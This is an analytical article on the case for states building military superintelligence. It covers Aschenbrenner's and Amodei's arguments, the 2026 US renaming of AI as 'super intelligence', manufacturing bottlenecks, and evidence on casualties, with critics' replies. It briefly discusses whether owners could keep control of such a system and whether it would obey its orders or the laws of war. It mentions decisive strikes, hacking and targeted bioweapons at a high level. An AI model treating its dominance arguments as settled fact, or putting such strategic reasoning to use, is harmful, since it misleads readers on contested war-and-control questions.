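# Why States Might Build Military Superintelligence: The Arguments and Their Critics

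## What military superintelligence means

Military superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system, far more capable than the best human experts, that a state would use to design weapons, plan and command operations, or control forces directly. No state has shown that it has one. Some strategists and AI researchers argue that states should build it. They often describe it as the next step in a long history of technology making wars shorter and cleaner.

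Supporters of military superintelligence make three arguments. One is that the first state to have it could quickly defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024. Another is that fewer people would die in wars fought by machines, which would act faster and aim better than people can. The third is that rivals will build it whatever anyone else does, so a state that holds back will be at the mercy of one that doesn't. Critics reply that a race to build such systems would create the dangers that states hope to escape by racing.

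### Superintelligence, AGI and the AI that armed forces use now

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a mind which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A machine slightly better than a good general would not qualify, because it does not greatly exceed human performance. A machine that beats everyone at only one thing would not qualify either. Chess programs, for example, have beaten world champions for decades but cannot plan a supply convoy. For an army, the domains of interest would include physics, engineering, codebreaking, logistics and deception, and a superintelligence would outdo the best people in all of them.

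Bostrom thinks machines could get so far partly for physical reasons. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor completes about two billion cycles. Engineers can also add hardware to a computer, which nobody can do to a brain. Bostrom also allows for a collective form of superintelligence, in which many separate systems coordinate so well that the group can do far more than any member.

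Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence, requiring only that AI match humans across most intellectual tasks. An AGI could do the job of a competent staff officer or weapons engineer, while a superintelligence would outperform the whole staff or laboratory. Superintelligence might follow soon after AGI. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that AGI would very probably lead to superintelligence, since people can generally improve a technology once they have it, especially one that can help design its own successor. A hundred thousand copies of an AGI engineer, working day and night, might already amount to Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence.

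Lawmakers sometimes use AGI as a separate term. A June 2026 draft amendment from the House Rules Committee (2026) would set up an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study what AGI means for national security, analyse competition with China over it, and develop countermeasures to adversaries' military AI. But some military authors use "AGI" for something far beyond human ability, so readers have to look at what they expect the machine to do.

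Forecasters disagree about how close superintelligence is. The forecasting group Sentinel expects superhuman AI around 2028. It revised its forecast after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on November 5, 2026 that models inside the AI company Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as in late 2025. The computer scientist Ramez Naam, who gives a wider range of dates, objected that METR's conclusions are too hard to verify.

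The AI that armed forces use today differs from military superintelligence. The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and control, tracking the battlefield and combining intelligence from many sources. Much of the rest is office software. In December 2025 the Pentagon put GenAI.mil, a secure tool for generating text and other material, on the desktops of all its military personnel, civilians and contractors, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025).

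In a strategy memo of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out to accelerate American "Military AI Dominance" through both AI-enabled warfare and AI-enabled development of new capabilities. The plan has seven "pace-setting projects", according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Shephard Media's *US pledges to become "AI-first warfighting force"* describes one of them, Swarm Forge, as a competition to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI. The strategy is a large effort to spread existing AI through the military. The models that such programmes draw on are improving fast, but giving them to every unit is different from building an AI that outclasses every human expert.

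### The US government's "super intelligence"

Since September 2026 the word has also been the US government's official name for AI, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. President Donald Trump proposed the name "super intelligence" in a speech to the UN General Assembly, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked followers on the social network Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". On September 29 Trump signed the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law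 allows.

The order borrows the definition of AI already in federal law, which Giella quotes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). It covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Both Maven and a program that recommends films fit this definition, which does not mention matching or exceeding human ability. In *AI by any other name?*, a legal analysis of the order, Dickey calls the immediate change linguistic because statutes keep the old term and nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The order did give the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition to Congress.

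The White House justified the name by arguing that today's leading AI systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". In *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (2026), Lawler interprets the label as part of an effort to change the public narrative about AI. Some politicians have rejected the term. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier language model that is near or past "the high bar of super intelligence", which is much closer to Bostrom's usage. Giella found that the websites of the State and Energy departments use both terms.

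The change reached the Pentagon on November 13, when its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, who runs it, said its mission is to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive ..." (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Under the order's definition, this is a promise to use AI to keep American forces ahead, but someone who knows only Bostrom's definition could take it as an announcement that the United States is building a superintelligence to dominate its rivals.

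The second reading fits the facts better. The office's programmes, contracts and partnerships continue as before. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) summarised the department's position as a change of name and not of mission. Vincent notes that the new term does not mark a technological milestone, since academics and companies typically reserve "artificial superintelligence" for hypothetical future systems. Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts call the government's term "more aspirational than accurate".

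So the new name is not evidence that a military superintelligence exists or that anyone is building one, though it does not rule out such a project. To show that a project exists, somebody would have to identify a model, a budget or a programme with that goal.

### Three roles in war

People who argue about military superintelligence often mean different things by the term. It could refer to a system that invents weapons, one that plans and commands, or one that controls forces directly.

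One military use of a superintelligence is invention, which would not require connecting it to a weapon. A superintelligence in a laboratory might work out how to make a sensor that finds missile submarines in deep water. Engineers would build the sensor, and admirals would decide where to use it.

A planning and commanding system would sit in a headquarters. On the first night of an air campaign, it might pick 600 targets from satellite images and intercepted signals, assign aircraft to each, and redo the whole plan every few minutes as reports of losses came in. Pilots would still fly the aircraft and release the bombs.

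With direct control, a superintelligence might steer 10,000 drones over a front line and decide what each should attack, with no person involved between the decision and the strike. This would be an extreme case of what the strategists Hill and Gerras call "empowered military AI", meaning military AI that makes lethal decisions independently. Their term describes how much authority a machine has, so it could apply to an ordinary drone and not to a superintelligence that lacks that authority.

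An argument for giving superintelligence one of these roles may not support giving it another. If superintelligence would win wars by inventing weapons nobody can counter, that is a reason to use it for weapons research, but not to let it choose targets. If human commanders are too slow for modern combat, that supports machine command, and perhaps machine control, but weapons designers do not have to work that quickly. The claim that machines would spare civilians because they do not panic or take revenge is about the decision to fire, so it does not support using machines to design more destructive bombs.

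The dangers also differ. Engineers can test a design for months before anyone relies on it, and an officer can reject a bad plan, but nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong building.

These boundaries are less firm than they look. An officer with ten minutes to approve 600 targets has one second for each and is hardly making the decisions. Engineers who don't understand how a superintelligent design works may not know what to test for. A state could set out to build only an adviser but, under the pressure of war, hand over command without deciding to.

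### What "limiting casualties" can mean

The claim that superintelligence would save lives leaves open whose. "Limiting casualties" can mean fewer deaths among a state's own soldiers, among civilians, among enemy soldiers, or in total, and a weapon can lower one of these figures while raising another.

In a hypothetical war, a state attacks its neighbour with human troops, and 15,000 people die. If the state fought the same war with machines in place of most of its soldiers, almost none of its own people would die. But because assaults would put so few of its soldiers at risk, its commanders would storm positions they would otherwise have gone around, and more defenders would die.

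| Deaths (invented figures) | Attacker's soldiers | Defender's soldiers | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War with human troops | 2,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| War with machines | 100 | 11,000 | 5,000 | 16,100 |

The attacker's government could truthfully announce that the new weapons had cut its casualties by 95%, even though total deaths had risen by about 7% and civilians were no safer than before. If the defenders saw that they had no chance and surrendered on the first day, the numbers in every column would be lower. The example shows why evidence about one column cannot replace evidence about the others, but it does not show what superintelligence would do.

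Governments tend to care most about the deaths of their own soldiers, because the soldiers' families are voters. People who promote precision weapons, which strike a chosen point rather than an area as older weapons did, are mainly concerned with civilian deaths. Promises to limit casualties rarely cover enemy soldiers, although they make up most of the dead in many battles. Only the total number of deaths counts everyone equally, and it can be measured for a single war or over several decades. The longer count depends on how many wars there are as well as how deadly each one is.

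### Second-strike capability

Anyone who claims that superintelligence would defeat even a nuclear power has to account for second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. States protect this ability by hiding some of their weapons, above all in submarines, and by moving others around on land. To avoid retaliation, an attacker would need a nearly perfect disarming strike, one that destroys the weapons before their owner can use them. If a state has 200 warheads and the attacker destroys 95% of them, the remaining ten could still destroy several cities, and fear of that retaliation deters the attacker. Superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, a lead so large that even a nuclear-armed rival could not resist, only if it could find or disable nearly all of the hidden weapons, stop the surviving ones in flight, or keep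 the rival's leaders from giving the order to fire.

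## The case for building it to win decisively

In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the first state with superintelligence would hold a decisive military advantage over every other, including nuclear powers. Mateusz, who has written on the AI race for the research group Convergence Analysis, names it as one of the two essays that did most to spread the idea of racing. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner that April, by his own account because he asked outside experts to comment on a safety document. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The fund gives him a financial interest in the forecast but doesn't affect whether his reasoning is sound.

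The argument has four steps. First, AI learns to do AI research, and the resulting burst of progress produces superintelligence. Second, superintelligence fits decades of weapons development into a few years. Third, robot factories turn the new designs into enormous numbers of weapons. Fourth, a state with a lead of one to three years, or perhaps only months, can then defeat any opponent. Aschenbrenner defends the claim about AI research at length, with figures and replies to objections, but gives far less support for the claims about weapons, factories and victory.

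### Automating AI research

AI research would be automated first because a computer can do all of it. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner describes the work as reading papers, thinking of ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results. He estimates that the chips available by about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, soon at ten times human speed or more, compared with the few hundred researchers at a leading AI company when he wrote.

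Aschenbrenner measures the effect of automating AI research in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Better algorithms have been making AI about half an order of magnitude more efficient each year, which adds up to five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, over a decade. If automated researchers did ten years' work in one, that gain would come in a single year. He compares this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or from a preschooler to a smart high-school student, except that it would start from a machine already as good as the best AI engineers.

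One objection is that researchers need chips to run experiments, and 100 million of them would spend most of their time waiting. Aschenbrenner finds his friend James Bradbury's version most compelling. Universities have tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers, yet they contribute little to the most advanced models, and Bradbury thinks this is because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on the wrong problems and don't know what the companies know. His argument also requires only that a million times more research effort make progress ten times faster. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments would alone cut the computing power used on most projects by a factor of three to ten.

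Ideas also get harder to find, so the burst of progress might die out. Aschenbrenner answers with "napkin math". He estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, or a hundredfold in four years, and that the research staff at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold over such a period. That efficiency gain would let the same chips run a hundred times as many automated researchers, while the next hundredfold gain might need only ten times as many. In that case, progress would sustain itself. Critics can check the estimate, which rests on a few years of data and a guess about headcount.

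*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and an AI entrepreneur, accepts much of this argument. It imagines 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace. Even if they sped up research only tenfold, the paper argues, a decade of AI development could fit into a year. But it opposes any attempt to turn such a lead into a monopoly on power.

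### From AI research to weapons research

AI research is easy to automate because an algorithm can be devised and tested entirely on a computer. Weapons research lacks this advantage, since a new torpedo, for example, has to be tested in the water. Aschenbrenner's calculations are about algorithms, so they don't show how fast weapons would improve.

Aschenbrenner argues by comparison, asking readers to imagine the twentieth century's military advances happening in less than a decade. Armies would go from horses, rifles and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth aircraft and precision weapons a couple of years after that.

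He doesn't spell this out, but a century of progress in ten years means that each year of lead equals ten years of ordinary progress. A lead of two or three years would then equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which is the lead he credits to the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War and considers decisive. If superintelligence sped up weapons development only threefold, a two-year lead would equal six years of ordinary progress.

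Aschenbrenner assumes the rate of ten. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but adds that "no godlike advances are necessary" for a decisive advantage. That is reasonable, since the coalition's better gunsights and guided bombs in 1991 were not godlike advances. But it doesn't show that a lead of a year or two would produce a large enough advantage.

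Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, gives a better-supported estimate for biology. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, about the same rate as Aschenbrenner's. He reasons that a handful of people make many of the big discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than luck, and that some discoveries could have come decades earlier. But he is very sceptical that anyone could get a century of progress in one year, because experiments and hardware designs take a certain amount of time and need several rounds, however clever the designer.

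### Robot factories and the size of the lead

Inventions have to be turned into large numbers of weapons, and Aschenbrenner expects robots to do this. Once robots can do all physical work, he thinks factories will multiply until the leading state has "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones".

Aschenbrenner used to agree with sceptics that robots lag far behind chatbots. He now thinks that engineers have nearly solved the hardware and that the remaining difficulty is teaching robots to move and handle things, a problem that 100 million automated AI researchers could work on. He allows "a few years of delay" for training the robots, testing them in the physical world, and making enough of them in ordinary factories to staff the first robotic factories. He gives no production figures for any of these stages.

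The military advantage of a head start depends on how fast the robot economy grows. Aschenbrenner mentions rates from tens of percent a year to several doublings a year. Suppose two countries are identical except that one begins its industrial boom two years earlier. At 30% growth a year, the earlier starter's economy would be 1.7 times the size of the other's. With two doublings a year, it would be 16 times the size. States have lost wars against opponents with economies little more than half as large as their own, but few could resist an opponent with an economy 16 times larger.

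Aschenbrenner thinks that if AI improves fast enough, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive even before the factories are running. The leading state might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking them, threaten its officials with small swarms of drones, or develop biological weapons. He also expects better sensors and tiny drones to find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons.

This case assumes that the superintelligence does what its owners want. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups Aschenbrenner with others who hold a "dominance doctrine", and identifies its central belief as the belief that the owners will keep control of the machine. Aschenbrenner thinks control will be hard. He wants a lead of about two years partly so that the United States could stop for six months in the middle to work on safety. His forecast of victory applies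 only if that work succeeds.

### Winning "without taking significant casualties"

Aschenbrenner argues that a state with superintelligence would face "no contest" in a war against a state without it, because it could destroy its opponent's military power "without taking significant casualties".

The promise of few casualties covers only the winner's soldiers, not the loser's soldiers or civilians. Aschenbrenner's model for such a victory is the Gulf War, in which he counts 292 coalition dead and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. He also expects superintelligence to produce weapons of mass destruction with a thousand times the destructive power, and he mentions germs that would target particular ethnic groups. A state that won a war with such weapons could lose almost none of its own soldiers and still kill more people than any army in history.

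The rest of the argument implies low losses for the winner, because few of its people would be in danger if drones did the fighting and the enemy's communications failed before the first shot. The loser's losses would also be low only if the weapons disabled people instead of killing them, or if the loser surrendered early.

Aschenbrenner hopes that rivals would give up before any fighting. He proposes that the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clearly going to win the race. Washington would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on who could have the technology. He thinks they would agree because they would have no other option. The deal would have to come before a desperate rival tried to sabotage the American project, a danger Aschenbrenner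 himself raises.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment away from adversaries. The coalition would use its AI to gain "robust military superiority", and would offer AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei calls the military superiority the stick and the benefits the carrot. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become isolated, until they too were better off taking the offer than competing with a stronger opponent. Amodei hopes the result would be an "eternal 1991", named after the moment when the Cold War ended and democracies had the upper hand.

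In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still wants to arm democracies against autocracies, but "carefully and within limits", and he writes more than before about what democracies might do with such power at home. An ordinary army needs thousands of people to cooperate, and they may refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, whereas a few people could operate an army of drones. Amodei would therefore have democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That rules out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and calls for great caution with fully autonomous weapons.

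The latest and most detailed version is Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), which describes a coalition of sovereign states. Members would share chips and intelligence, and work together to make sure they had enough drones and cyberdefences. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally the whole world. Amodei also wants a ban on using autonomous weapons domestically, and wants courts or a legal panel to be able to switch them off.

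The military premise is still stated as strongly as before. Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. That is a gap of more than four centuries, whereas Aschenbrenner compares a three-year lead to a gap of 20 or 30 years. Neither calculates the figure, and the difference between their comparisons suggests how little anyone knows about the size of the advantage.

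Amodei wants to contain autocracies and gradually draw them in, rather than take their territory or install governments. The countries that joined would keep their sovereignty. Anthropic describes a similar aim in a post that sketches two scenarios for 2028. In the better one, the United States keeps its advantage in computing power, democracies set the rules for AI, and there is a good chance of working with China on safety. In the other, China catches up because Washington fails to tighten its controls on chips.

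But the offer depends partly on force. In his 2024 essay, Amodei asks adversaries to "give up competing with democracies" and not to fight "a superior foe", and the Chinese government might see little difference between that and surrender. The physicist Max Tegmark, who thinks the strategy would damage American security, reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Aschenbrenner's deal is milder on this point because it would leave autocracies alone at home, whereas Amodei hopes they will eventually change.

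Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. Those failures are evidence against using military superiority to change how other countries are run, but much weaker evidence against using it to destroy an army or deter an invasion.

Mateusz also complains that people who favour racing rarely explain how they would use a lead, though he partly exempts Amodei. If China were about to catch up, the coalition would have to attack, sabotage Chinese projects or accept losing its superiority. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, when it was well ahead in nuclear weapons.

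### From a design to a fielded force

A weapon design can't help win a war until someone builds the weapon. Amodei illustrates the general point with an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. He writes that even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would similarly run into physical limits, such as the time it takes to build hardware.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the problems of AI strategy into "tame" ones, which have clear criteria for success, and "wicked" ones, which have no neat solution. They class designing military drones as tame, and securing supply chains and reorganising armed forces around AI as wicked. They also want states to make their own drones and AI chips, which suggests they don't think good designs are enough.

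In a hypothetical case, a superintelligence takes one month to design a missile interceptor that would have taken human engineers five years. To get the 3,000 interceptors it wants, the state still has to test the design, build and equip a factory, and run the production line.

| Months (invented figures) | Human designers | Superintelligent designer | Superintelligent designer and robot factory |
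|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Testing | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Building the factory | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| Making 3,000 interceptors | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 125 | 66 | 21 |

With an ordinary factory, superintelligence produces the design 60 times faster but the finished force only 1.9 times faster, in five and a half years instead of more than ten. A state with a two-year lead would therefore have a tested interceptor and a half-built factory, but no interceptors ready to fire, when its rival's superintelligence produced the same design.

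The rival would face the same delay, so if both countries built at the same speed, the leader would still finish two years earlier. But a rival with better industry could overtake it. If the rival needed only 12 months to build its factory and then made 300 interceptors a month, it would finish eight months before the leader. Aschenbrenner warns that China could similarly outbuild the United States in datacenters, noting that in a decade China added about as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has. The same ability to build quickly would help China build factories.

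In the example, a two-year lead equals a little under four years of ordinary progress, far less than the 20 or 30 years in Aschenbrenner's comparison. A superintelligence could broaden the lead by working on hundreds of weapons at once, but those weapons would have to share the same test ranges, factories and skilled workers.

Aschenbrenner's answer to this is robot factories. He agrees with economists that when machines take over most of a job, the remaining part sets the pace, but he thinks robots would take over that part too. He expects regulation and public resistance to slow the civilian use of robots, but thinks military competition could force governments to remove these obstacles. In the table's last column, robots build the factory in six months and make 1,000 interceptors a month, so the whole job takes 21 months and fits inside a two-year lead.

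But the state has to get the robots first. If that took three years, and the state designed and tested its interceptor in the meantime, it would have all 3,000 after 45 months. That is shorter than 66 months but still nearly twice as long as the lead. The next new weapon would take only 21 months, and the benefit would grow with each one after that. Robot factories therefore help most in a long contest and do little for a state that is a few months ahead.

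Testing would become the longest stage, and tests can fail. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American attempt during the Cold War to build a shield against nuclear missiles. Despite heavy spending, an impenetrable shield proved unfeasible.

### The forecast and AI in 2026

The forecast has held up well for AI research. In the more cautious of his two timetables, Aschenbrenner expected AI in 2026 or 2027 to do much of an engineer's work, with blind spots, and to make research 1.5 to 2 times as fast. He expected systems that could do more than 90% of the research a year later, and superintelligence by about 2029. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies, four years after it could barely write a coherent line. He reported similar gains in mathematics, physics, biology and finance.

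The forecast has the least support on manufacturing, the step that has to turn an advantage in intelligence into an advantage in weapons. The gains on Amodei's list are in mostly mental work, and progress there is weak evidence about assembly lines. Hendrycks and colleagues called humanoid robots "rudimentary" in 2025. In January 2026 Amodei still described faster robot development as something powerful AI would bring later, and noted that most of the drones in Ukraine were not fully autonomous.

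Hacking could get around the problem of manufacturing weapons, since software needs no factory. Amodei says Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", and he considers it proof that AI models now matter to national strategy. The model is also the best evidence so far for Aschenbrenner's idea that a lead of months might be enough to win decisively.

But finding a flaw in software is only part of attacking an army. Mateusz gives the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. It took years of preparation, in which the attackers had to gather intelligence and arrange the conditions for the worm to work. He thinks AI will be slower to master this preparation because there is less data to train it on. China would also be a harder target than Iran, with more and better-trained engineers and strong reasons to protect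 its AI programme. A few months' lead would be most dangerous to a country whose military networks the attacker had already studied for years.

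## The case for building it to save lives

Aschenbrenner promises low casualties only to the winning side. A broader argument holds that superintelligence would make war less deadly for nearly everyone. Air-power historians, roboticists and military writers have each defended parts of it. Put together, the parts make an argument like this:

1. States already try to limit casualties.
2. Better sensing, aim and judgement have made wars less deadly.
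3. A superintelligence would have more of all three than any human force.
4. So a state that built one would be pursuing a goal that states already accept.

The claim that states try to limit casualties has good support, at least for the United States. Holland writes in *Fighting with Conscience* that American air commanders since the Second World War have tried to end wars quickly, and that a sense of morality has tended to keep them from attacking civilians directly. There were terrible exceptions, such as the firebombing of Tokyo. But leaders have sometimes given up a military advantage to avoid killing civilians. Hallion writes in *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare* that the American-led coalition stopped its strategic bombing of Baghdad for ten days in 1991, after an attack on the city's Al Firdos command bunker killed several hundred people sheltering there. The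 coalition did this despite clear evidence that the Iraqi leadership was trying to rebuild what earlier attacks had destroyed.

A superintelligence would, by definition, be better than any human at working out who is in a building and what a bomb would do to them. Whether it would use that ability to spare them depends on its goals and orders. The case for building it also assumes that doing so would not create dangers that outweigh the lives it saved. Most of the historical evidence is about whether better technology has already saved lives.

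### Bombs per target

The evidence people quote most often is the fall in the number of bombs needed to hit one target. A US Air Force report of September 1991, which FAS's *Laser Guided Bombs* quotes, gives 9,000 bombs for a target the size of an aircraft shelter in the Second World War and 300 in Vietnam. "Today we can do it with one laser-guided munition," the report adds. Hallion gives a fuller version:

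| War | Typical miss (feet) | Unguided bombs needed | Aircraft needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 3,300 | 9,070 | 3,024 |
| Korea | 1,000 | 1,100 | 550 |
| Vietnam | 400 | 176 | 44 |

Hallion worked out the aircraft figures himself but took the bomb figures from a chart that Air Force headquarters produced in autumn 1990, before the Gulf War began. The bomb figures are estimates rather than combat counts. They show how many 2,000-pound unguided bombs, dropped from medium altitude, would give a 90% chance of hitting a target 60 feet by 100 feet. The typical miss, meaning the distance from the target within which half the bombs land, was 2.5 times as large in Korea as in Vietnam. The bombs therefore spread over 6.25 times the area, which raises the number needed from 176 for Vietnam to 1,100 for Korea. The same rule would give about 12,000 bombs for the Second World War, so the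 chart's figure for that war must involve some other assumption.

Other versions of the series give different figures. Bloomgarden and Conetta give 1,500 bomber flights for the Second World War, half of Hallion's figure, and add that in the Gulf War the job took 30 unguided bombs or one laser-guided bomb. These differences hardly matter because the overall fall is from thousands of bombs to one.

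But in 1991 the coalition used far more than one bomb per target on average. The General Accounting Office, which audited the air campaign for Congress, found that the coalition used an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones on each target it destroyed. Many of those targets were much bigger than an aircraft shelter, and destroying a target takes more than hitting it. Even so, 55 tons is less than 1 percent of the 9,070 tons in the Second World War calculation.

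The series measures the attacker's effort, not deaths. The claim that lives were saved is inferred from it, because if fewer bombs go astray, fewer should land on homes. That is reasonable when the targets and bomb sizes stay the same. But the defence analyst Conetta (2017) points out that a 2,000-pound bomb kills or severely damages almost everything within 35 metres, so a perfect hit can still kill the people next door. It can also kill civilians inside the target, as happened at Al Firdos.

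Hallion has better evidence about enemy soldiers. After the Gulf War, an Iraqi battalion commander told an American interrogator that air attacks had killed one of his men and wounded two, although they had hit all his vehicles. Hallion concludes that war is now "significantly more humane" because attackers can destroy an army's equipment without killing its soldiers. The commander's story shows that this can happen, but it covers only one battalion, and by Aschenbrenner's count at least 20,000 Iraqis died in the war.

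### American war deaths

The other historical evidence is the fall in American military deaths. These figures come from Defense Department records, which the Congressional Research Service's *American War and Military Operations Casualties* (2020) compiles:

| War | All US military deaths | Deaths from enemy action |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 405,399 | 291,557 |
| Korea | 36,574 | 33,739 |
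| Vietnam | 58,220 | 47,434 |
| Gulf War | 383 | 148 |
| Afghanistan, 2001–2014 | 2,349 | 1,845 |
| Iraq, 2003–2011 | 4,492 | 3,519 |

Better weapons explain only part of the fall in American deaths between the Second World War and the Gulf War. Far fewer Americans served in the Gulf War theatre, about 695,000 compared with more than 16 million in the Second World War. The risk to each person also fell, from about one death for every 40 who served to one for every 1,800, but the Gulf War was very short. In Iraq after 2003, American forces had better weapons than in 1991 but lost nearly 12 times as many people, because they stayed for years to fight an insurgency.

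Medicine and body armour probably helped as well. In the Second World War, about 2.3 Americans survived their wounds for every one who died from enemy action, compared with about nine in Iraq. Saving wounded soldiers and destroying enemy weapons both lower the death toll, and we can't separate their effects using the table.

The larger problem is that the table covers only American military personnel. Conetta estimates that the wars and the chaos that followed killed 300,000 people in Iraq and 160,000 in Afghanistan. By those estimates, American troops made up less than 2% of the dead. The table is good evidence that the United States has become better at protecting its own forces, but it provides almost no evidence about how anyone else has fared.

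### Machines in place of soldiers

The simplest way for machines to save lives is to do the dangerous jobs. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Arkin and Sukhatme, 2015), a paper for American computer scientists, lists several. Robots can scout a building before soldiers enter it, cargo drones can replace convoys on mined roads, and bomb-disposal robots have already saved many lives. If one soldier can supervise several machines, an army also needs fewer people near the fighting.

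Arkin and Sukhatme describe the result as "a potential reduction in friendly casualties". They list protecting civilians among the concerns nobody has yet addressed. Some of this reduction requires little machine intelligence. For example, a technician usually steers a bomb-disposal robot by remote control. Superintelligence would add most in jobs that still need a person on the spot, such as searching a house where some people are armed and others are hiding.

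Taking soldiers off the battlefield could also put civilians in more danger. The 2025 essay *Ghost in the Machine* argues that killing people will remain the aim of wars between machines, because human suffering does most to break a country's political will. A government that has lost 5,000 drones can order more. An enemy that wants it to give in, and has few soldiers left to kill, may attack cities instead. The essay describes a Russian rocket and drone attack in January 2024 that killed dozens of Ukrainian civilians and damaged a maternity hospital. Russia still had many soldiers in the field at the time, so the attack shows what drones make possible, but it doesn't show that a shortage of human targets caused it.

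### Machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist and co-author of the 2015 paper, is better known for a more ambitious argument in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do. A frightened soldier who hears movement behind a door may shoot first, while a robot can wait to see who comes out because waiting risks a machine and not a soldier's life. A robot also won't take revenge on a village after a soldier dies. And it need not share the tendency of people under stress to see what they expect to see, which Arkin thinks contributed to an American warship's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988.

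Arkin compares the machines with real soldiers, without claiming that the machines would be perfect. Soldiers sometimes commit crimes and cover up for each other. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, cites research suggesting that up to 45% of American soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. A machine that recorded everything it saw could make such crimes harder to hide.

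One objection is that the laws of war call for judgement that nobody knows how to program. Soldiers must tell combatants from civilians, and they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, reviewed 45 studies from 2013 to 2023 on autonomous weapons and found that attempts to turn these laws into software had mostly failed. They knew of no practical way for a machine to judge whether the expected harm would be excessive. AI has improved a great deal since those studies. A superintelligence would almost certainly understand the laws of war better than any officer, so the harder question is whether it would obey them.

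Even an obedient machine would be only as humane as its orders. Gordon Johnson, of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, said of military robots in 2005, "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." But a robot that reliably follows an order to spare a hospital would also follow an order to destroy one. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to carry out a massacre, and a machine without anger may also lack pity. *Ghost in the Machine* notes that elected governments chose to burn Tokyo and drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and doubts that "moral algorithms" would have stopped them. Arkin's argument applies to crimes that soldiers commit in fear or rage, but not to killing that leaders calmly decide on.

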